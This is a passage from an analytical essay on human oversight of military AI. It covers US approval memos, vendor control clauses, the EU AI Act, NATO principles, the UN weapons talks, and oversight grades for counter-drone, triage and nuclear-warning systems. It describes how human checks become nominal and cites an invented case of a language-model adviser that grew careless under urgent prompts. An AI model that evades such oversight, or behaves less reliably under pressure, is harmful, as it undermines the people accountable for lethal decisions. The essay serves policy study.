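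That approach is a sensible way to stop three offices from reviewing the same file about a jammer, but it is harder to apply to a learned system. Engineers can't tell by inspection whether retraining has created a new risk, so they have to test the new version before they can say that it needs no review. The announcement does not settle whether each new version of the network counts as a different configuration, though on a strict reading it would.

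ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must also use existing documentation when another part of the government has cleared the same component, use case or test result. But a network's good results at a desert base with no civil flying are little evidence of how it will handle paragliders. The air base could reuse the other base's analysis of the launcher and the approval switch, but should still measure false alarms on its own traffic.

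When tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim or conditional approvals. A month without a failure at the air base would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 280. An interim approval based on that evidence would be defensible if it set a low limit on the number of shots, but much less so without that limit.

The memo also makes refusing a request harder than approving one. An official who refuses must send a signed explanation to the joint task force for counter-drone work, and a request unanswered after 30 days goes to the secretary's office. Officials who refuse because they doubt the operators' catch rate must therefore put their doubts in writing, but the announcement mentions no similar duty for those who accept the rate on trust. Delay can also kill people, and commanders who have waited months for a jammer will welcome the change.

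### Vendors who can change or disable a model

A company that runs a language model can alter it overnight or cut off a customer, a risk that older weapons rarely posed. NSPM-11 also addresses this risk, by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, or disable, degrade or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

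This should help anyone who tests such systems, since a supplier that improved a model without notice could invalidate months of evidence. A drawback is that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault during an operation can warn the government but must not retain the power to switch the model off on its own. It is also unclear whether a model trained to refuse certain requests "prevents use".

Agency heads are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. They can grant waivers of up to one year, for example for testing or urgent operations. Many people consider the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic the reason for the clause on ending contracts, and Nguyen and Horowitz discuss the memorandum in that context in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

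Anthropic wanted to keep contractual limits on the use of its Claude models, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's language models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law and the chain of command should govern how the military fights, and that a supplier should not be able to withdraw a tool during a war.

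Language models' errors in simulated conflicts support Anthropic's doubts about their reliability, although those tests did not involve Anthropic's current models or real weapons. But a company's terms of use are a weak public safeguard, since the company can change them and a competitor may not have them. The Pentagon is also right that it cannot plan operations around a supplier's consent. Without limits set by suppliers, however, the Pentagon's own rules have to restrain its use of AI, and it is rewriting the most important of those rules.

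The memorandum does not resolve the litigation, and by its own terms it creates no rights a company could enforce in court against the government. A bar on fully autonomous weapons would also not affect most current targeting work. The Washington Post reported that US forces used Anthropic's AI on nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. If a person approved each target, the more pressing question would be how much that person could check.

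### European and NATO rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit legal clause on human oversight, but it does not apply to weapons. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

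The EU AI Act is stricter than the defence rules because it mentions automation bias and requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. But it doesn't set the share of errors they must catch, and for many high-risk uses the supplier assesses its own product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The requirement for two people to check a result has the same weakness as any second check, since both may be looking at the same misleading image.

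Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National security remains the responsibility of EU governments, and the act's preamble adds that international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the act can apply to a product in one setting but not in another. If a company sold the air base's classifier to a civilian airport for a high-risk use, the company would have to design it so that people could oversee it effectively. It could sell the military the same design or a version without the oversight features.

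The European Defence Agency's guidance on trustworthy AI does not fill this gap, because it gives nobody the power to approve or refuse a system. National ministries keep that power. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, but a lawyer who assumes during that review that the operator is competent has the same problem as the British risk assessor.

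NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the closest of these to oversight, requires appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to detect unintended consequences and disengage a system that misbehaves. As with the American definition of controllability, a force could satisfy this principle by installing a good off switch, even if the operator was poor. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2024 that a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could make the principles testable.

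Allies need such a standard because they use each other's systems. British officials must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy, and they need a statement of ethical assurance for it. American approval alone would therefore not be enough for a British base to adopt an American counter-drone system. The officials should also ask who operated the system in the American tests, because a catch rate measured on crews with different training, or with a second radar on their screens, would be weak evidence of how British crews would perform.

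### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service notes that no binding global treaty on autonomous weapons exists and that states have not even agreed on a definition. In early September 2026, negotiators in Geneva had a draft that would have required such weapons to work predictably and reliably, and a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. American and Russian diplomats had these provisions removed, along with one on ethical considerations, according to Fakti.bg and UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Both relay a single Washington Post report, which relied on three people familiar with the talks. The Ukrainian outlet Главком, in *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, adds that the changes were made in about 15 hours of closed meetings on the last day, and quotes a Human Rights Watch official who expects more civilian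 casualties and less accountability as a result. Even defenders of the deleted target-check requirement had not proposed a way to measure how often such checks catch a mistake. Supporters of a treaty cite the bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines as evidence that global rules can change how armies fight. States were due to meet again in November to decide whether to seek a formal mandate.

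## Matching oversight to consequence and context

Defence rules leave much of the choice between approval, veto and delegation to the people who field each system. They could choose by grading each use of the software separately. The grade would start from the harm a failure could do, then be adjusted for the conditions of use and for whether the named supervisor could really supervise. In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) worked out much of the basis for this approach. Researchers working with NATO have described what real human control consists of.

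### Judging severity

To judge severity, a team can ask how many people a failure could harm, whether the harm could be undone, and whether it could set off a wider conflict. Someone wrongly detained can be released, whereas a death is permanent. Shooting down a neighbouring state's patrol aircraft might kill only two people and still start a war, so a casualty count would rank it far too low. The worst of the three answers should therefore set the grade, because an average would let a low casualty count offset a serious risk of war.

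| Use | People an error could harm | Can anyone undo the harm? | Could it escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance forecasting that can only add inspections | Normally none | Yes, at the cost of time and parts | No |
| Triage of intelligence images | None directly, but many if a strike follows | Yes, until someone acts on the image | Only through a later decision |
| Counter-drone system | From one person to everyone aboard an airliner | No | Yes, if the aircraft is foreign |
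| Missile-attack warning | Millions | No | Yes, to nuclear war |

A team can answer these questions by looking at what the system is connected to and who is nearby. For example, it can tell that an interceptor could destroy a light aircraft without waiting for an accident. Likelihood is much harder to judge. In the air-base example, whose figures are illustrative, testers need about 30,000 representative civil tracks to check the commander's limit, and a new version of the network could make their result obsolete.

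Severity still involves judgement, especially when the harm is indirect, because even a typing error in a memo could lead to war if one assumes enough unlikely steps in between. The team should write down each step between the software's error and the worst outcome the team considers plausible, so that a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

Grading on severity alone also ignores how often a system errs. Suppose two systems each kill one person per error, but one errs once in 100 uses and the other once in 100,000. Over 10,000 uses, the first would kill about 100 people and the second probably nobody. Both would get the same oversight, and the team behind the first could not earn lighter oversight by reducing its errors. A reasonable compromise is to let severity set the starting level of oversight, and to let a team argue for less only with test results from the conditions in which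 it will use the system. A high measured error rate should always count against the system, because a few dozen trials can reveal a common error even though they cannot rule out a rare one.

### Adjusting for context

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the SIPRI–ICRC study, start from the problem that whoever switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They argue that the user must still have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and exercise judgement over each specific attack. The study describes three kinds of control that make this possible:

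- Limits on the weapon restrict its targets, area, running time and effects, and make it stop or destroy itself if it malfunctions.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians away, for example with an exclusion zone at sea, or barriers and warning signs on land.
- Human-machine interaction lets people watch the weapon, veto its choices and switch it off.

The ICRC (2022) called for similar regulation of autonomous weapons. Its suggestions include using them only against targets that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present.

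At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts applied these controls to invented but realistic weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that probably no single mix of controls suits every situation. Tightening one kind of control can often make up for weakness in another. For instance, they want stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings when targets arrive too fast for human judgement.

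The presence of civilians affects how much a force can delegate. A soldier may surrender, or a civilian may join the fighting, at any moment. According to the study, weapons aimed at people will therefore probably need close human involvement in all circumstances. For weapons that attack only equipment, live supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases where the other limits already protect civilians.

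Enemy interference and poor communications can cut off the supervisor. If an enemy jams the radio link, supervision with veto becomes delegation, probably at the worst moment, so the weapon needs limits that would be acceptable without any supervision. Where no enemy can interfere, supervision can vary during a mission. It can be light while a drone flies to its area and close once the drone is armed and searching.

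Any measured error rate becomes less reliable as conditions differ more from those in which the system was tested. A team that moves a system from a desert to a port should treat the likelihood of failure as unknown again. Until it has new test results, it should go back to a level of oversight based only on how severe a failure would be.

The team then has to check that its planned supervision would work. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out six dimensions of human control developed by a NATO team. The person supervising the system needs a real choice of actions, the means to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. All six are matters of degree. A person included mainly to satisfy policy, with little or no influence,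 has only "nominal" control.

At the air base, an operator who receives 40 recommendations in an hour but has time to check only 30 (again illustrative figures) can refuse a recommendation but can't properly consider them all. A NATO research group drafted sample requirements for such cases, including "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand and act, and left each project team to supply a measurable figure. The base could set two minutes per recommendation, but a less scrupulous project team could choose whatever figure its system already meets.

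The number of supervisors also matters. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. Four drones with one weapon each would need nine people, and a swarm of 100 such drones would need 201. Few forces would assign that many people to a swarm. Using a swarm with fewer is more honestly called delegation, and should be limited accordingly.

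### Maintenance forecasts and intelligence images

Forecasting when helicopter parts will wear out is a low-severity use of AI if the software can only add inspections to a fixed schedule, because an error then usually just wastes work. Engineers have days to look at the results, no civilians are nearby, and an enemy would find it hard to interfere. It is therefore enough to set limits and let the software act within them. The most useful limit is on scale, because a faulty update could ground half the fleet overnight. A commander might let the software ground two helicopters a day and require a person's consent for more.

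If the same software is allowed to postpone inspections, a missed crack could kill everyone on board. An engineer should approve each postponement using evidence that the software did not produce, such as an oil sample. There is ample time for this check. A fixed maximum interval adds protection, since no forecast could keep a part in service beyond it.

Triage software sorts intelligence images so that analysts see the most urgent ones first. A wrong ranking harms nobody by itself, but analysts may miss a missile launcher, or a wrongly flagged lorry may end up on a target list. Requiring analysts to approve every ranking would defeat the purpose of the software. It can sort the images on its own, provided that analysts also check a random sample of those it ranked low, because they cannot overrule the ranking of an image they never see.

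Suppose the software discards 9,500 of 10,000 images a day, and 1% of those discarded, or 95, show something important. Analysts who check 190 of the discarded images each day will find about two of the 95. The sample hardly reduces the number of misses, but over a month it yields about 57 examples. That is enough for a fair estimate of the miss rate, and may reveal that an enemy has changed its camouflage.

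Oversight has to become stricter once an image supports a proposed target. A person should then approve the target based on a separate source. The file should also show which labels came from software, because a later reader may otherwise mistake a sorting label for an analyst's finding.

### One counter-drone system in two places

The air base's network could also run on a remote test range or beside a civil airport. The figures here are illustrative and assume the error rate of 1 in 200 civil tracks applies at both sites. A real team would have to check that assumption.

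On the range, the airspace is closed and perhaps two stray civil aircraft enter it each year. At 1 error in 200, the network would mislabel one of them as hostile about once a century. Even at ten times that error rate, it would do so about once a decade, and range officers can reduce the risk further by arming the system only when a separate radar shows no civil traffic. No enemy is there to jam the link, and staff can stay under cover from falling debris. It is reasonable to let the system fire without approval for each shot, within a fixed sector and a cap on shots, while an officer stands ready to stop the test. Requiring approval for every shot would add little safety and make it impossible to test the system against a fast swarm.

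Beside the airport, the network might process 100,000 civil tracks a year and raise 500 false alarms. The commander's limit of 1 wrongful engagement per 10,000 tracks would then permit ten a year, some of which could involve airliners. That limit suited a quieter base but has to change here. If the commander would accept one wrongful engagement a century, the operator could miss only 1 false alarm in 50,000. To demonstrate that, testers would have to stage about 150,000 false alarms without the operator missing one. The network may make far fewer errors on airliners, which look little like small drones, but the base would have to measure this separately.

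Approval before action is therefore necessary beside the airport but far from sufficient. The base should start with responses that people can reverse. The software can alert the control tower by itself, and controllers can then hold departures and divert arrivals. This clears the sky and temporarily makes the airport more like the range. An operator could then check transponder signals and the controllers' radar before approving a shot, while a mechanical stop keeps the weapon from pointing at the approach path. Jamming is not an easy alternative, because it could disrupt the airport's radio and navigation signals.

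Clearing the airspace takes time, and a drone may arrive before that is done. The base would then need a shorter-range weapon that cannot reach the approach path, or have to accept that some drones will get through. An approval that covers "the counter-drone system" without naming a site leaves all of this undecided.

### Missile warning and nuclear decisions

A missile attack warning carries the most severe consequences and leaves only minutes to decide. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Even a leader with sole control of the launch order could act on a false picture that software had assembled.

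Public commitments differ in whether they cover this information as well as the final decision. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Main public commitments | Do they cover information for the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France in 2022; joint statement with China in 2024; a May 2026 report that promises a human in the loop "in all cases" | Yes, in the 2022 and 2026 texts |
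| Britain | The joint paper of 2022; its own promise of human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | Yes, in the joint paper |
| France | The joint paper of 2022, which its 2026 national report noted again | Yes |
| China | Joint statement with the United States in 2024; a 2025 white paper that wants all relevant weapons under human control | Not expressly |

The 2022 paper promises human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This commitment is broader than the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a government could still argue that an early step, such as software filtering satellite data, is not "critical". The US Congress used narrower wording in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which protects "positive human actions" in carrying out the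 president's decisions.

None of these promises has an agreed definition. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign a non-binding declaration in Seoul that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of 85 countries at a later summit in A Coruña signed principles on military AI in general, and that the United States and China did not.

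Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* also reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

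The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* gives a more practical minimum. Decision-makers must know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels in those assessments, and have the authority and time to disregard them. At a warning centre, software could flag unusual data for officers and compare sensor readings, but people should use an independent source to confirm each step towards declaring that an attack is under way.

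Illustrative figures show why independent checks matter. Suppose a satellite warning system raises one false alarm every two years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. If the system never misses an attack, only about 1 alarm in 500 is real. If a separate radar wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000, a confirmed alarm is real about two times in three, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of answering an attack that never happened. If the radar data passed through the same AI model as the satellite data, their errors might coincide, and the second check would be much less useful.

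Officers also have to be free to doubt the machine. Stanislav Petrov broke protocol when he dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that he told the BBC 30 years later that "nobody would have said a word against it" had he passed the warning up the chain of command. A human check is of little use in a warning centre that punishes officers for delay but never for passing on a false alarm.

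### A few seconds to decide

A warship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second and detected nine kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If the ship has to fire by the halfway point, a person has 15 seconds to judge one missile, or 1.5 seconds each for ten that arrive together. These figures are illustrative, but no plausible figures would give a person time to review a large salvo carefully.

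Approval before action then becomes nominal. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people only rubber-stamp the machine's choice, the weapon is in effect autonomous, "masquerading" as remote-controlled. This is also unfair to the operator, who becomes what Boardman and McNeish call a "moral crumple zone", a person who is there to absorb the blame for actions they could not influence. A force in this position must either delegate within tight limits or not deploy the system.

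Delegation is defensible for the ship because people can limit what the system engages and when. It can engage only objects that fly low and very fast towards the ship, which excludes airliners at cruising height and most small civil aircraft. The captain can switch it on only when an attack is likely, announce an exclusion zone, and switch it off afterwards. Boardman and McNeish accept that when a defence has to react this fast, people may only be able to control it beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues insist that decisions made during design or procurement cannot replace judgement about the specific attack. Control exercised beforehand can still include that judgement if the captain switches the system on for ten minutes in waters he has just surveyed, but not if he leaves it on for a month.

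A force should not deploy a checkpoint gun in automatic mode. The gun might have four seconds to determine whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and attackers drive the same cars as everyone else. A speed threshold in the software would not distinguish a bomber from a frightened driver. No limit on the weapon or its surroundings would exclude civilians, because the checkpoint exists for civilians to pass through.

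It can, however, change how much time there is. A car travelling at 15 metres a second covers the last 60 metres in four seconds, but if concrete blocks slow it to 3 metres a second, it takes 20. A guard can use the extra time, which faster software would not have provided, to give a warning and look at the driver.

Missile warning does not qualify for delegation, even though its decision time is also short, because no limit on area or number of shots could make a mistaken nuclear launch tolerable. Leaders who need more time have to gain it by other means, such as relying on submarines that would survive a first strike.

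### Objections

Grading oversight by the severity of a single error can neglect small errors that add up. According to Arab News, AI reportedly raised the output of Israeli analysts from some 50 targets a year to a peak of 100 a day, which would be 36,500 a year if sustained. If 2% of targets were wrong at both rates, a figure used only for illustration, the number of wrong targets would rise from 1 a year to 730. Grading should therefore cover the expected volume of use as well as the severity of a single error, and approval should lapse when use exceeds that volume. This will not catch harm spread across many systems that each stay below their own threshold.

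Project teams also have reasons to under-rate the risk of their own systems. Under British rules, for example, a lower rating keeps approval closer to the team. Civilian regulation has a similar problem. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, explains that the EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk and matches human oversight of high-risk systems to their risk, autonomy and context. She reports criticism that suppliers have considerable freedom to decide what triggers oversight, but considers the framework a solid start. In defence, an outside reviewer should grade severity before the team can claim that its operator reduces the risk. Reviewers who will never use the system may err towards caution, so the team should be able to appeal with evidence.

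Commanders will object most strongly that people die when strict oversight makes defences react late. Vincent reported that Hegseth, in a corrected memo of 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Recording that risk is useful, but officials who must record only that risk will tend to approve requests.

Choosing between human approval and delegation requires comparing the risks of both. In an illustrative swarm attack, requiring approval before action lets through two more drones than delegation would, and together they kill one person on average. Delegation raises the chance of shooting down a civil aircraft from 0.1% to 1%. If the aircraft carries four people, delegation adds an average of 0.036 deaths and is clearly the better choice. If it carries 150, as in the case near the airport, delegation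 adds 1.35 deaths and approval is better. However, an increase of 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.9 would reverse that second result, and no base could measure so small a difference. Where the figures are this close, the base should focus on clearing the airspace faster. The law also protects civilians in ways that a comparison of average deaths does not capture.

Grades also become outdated. A triage tool approved for sorting photographs may be the main source of a target list a year later, although nobody decided that it should be. Approvals should specify the purpose and place of use and expire on a fixed date. Boardman and McNeish think forces will also have to reassess human control during operations, as the surroundings and command structure change, and they expect that doing this quickly will be difficult.

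### Reassessment after a failure

Expiry dates do not help when a dangerous fault is discovered in the first month. Under most rules, a review is repeated when the system or its use changes. In a paper for the Asser Institute, Kwik describes an invented case in which drones misidentify local clothing, and points out that neither the system nor its use had changed. The fault had been there from the start, but people had only just learned of it. He proposes that such knowledge should reopen the legal review, which would stay provisional for as long as the weapon is in service.

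A full review may take longer than the operation, so commanders also have to act on early reports. In Kwik's example, one commander might stop using the drones, another might use them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, and a third might use them only to intercept attacks in places without civilians. Kwik would accept all three responses, but not a commander who only checked that nobody nearby was wearing distinctive dress. The reports show only that the drones misidentify local people, and clothing is still a guess at the cause. Likewise, after a near miss with a paraglider at dusk, the air base should not engage any slow, unpowered object at any hour until engineers can narrow down the cause.

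Kwik is stricter about his language-model adviser, whose answers became less careful when officers wrote urgent prompts. Banning words such as "faster" might fix the known problem. But a model affected by urgency may also be affected by anger or desperation, so he considers it most prudent to withdraw the adviser and test it extensively.

Units have to share their error reports for any of this to work. As an illustration, suppose five bases run the same network and each expects a certain kind of error once every five months. One error in a month at one base would look like bad luck. Five errors across all five in the same month would happen by chance only about once in 270 months. But nobody would notice unless someone collected the reports.

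A supervisor can also check for breaches of preset limits. TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024) describes Lieutenant Colonel Ilse Verdiesen's method for checking whether a weapon kept to criteria such as its permitted area, and investigating any breach. She applied it in a simulation. The method would not flag Kwik's drones if they killed civilians inside the permitted area, so a force also has to find out whom its weapons hit. Kwik cites research that American post-strike assessments mostly examine whether the strike achieved its military aim and rarely account for civilian harm.

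Kwik concedes that all this takes staff, communications and surveillance aircraft that commanders may need elsewhere, and he offers it as good practice rather than existing law. This practice also cannot prevent the first failure. That may be tolerable for a maintenance tool, but the first failure of a nuclear warning system could start a nuclear war and leave no chance to correct the system. Its operators have to learn from exercises and from false alarms that somebody caught, and investigate each of those as thoroughly as if it had led to a launch.
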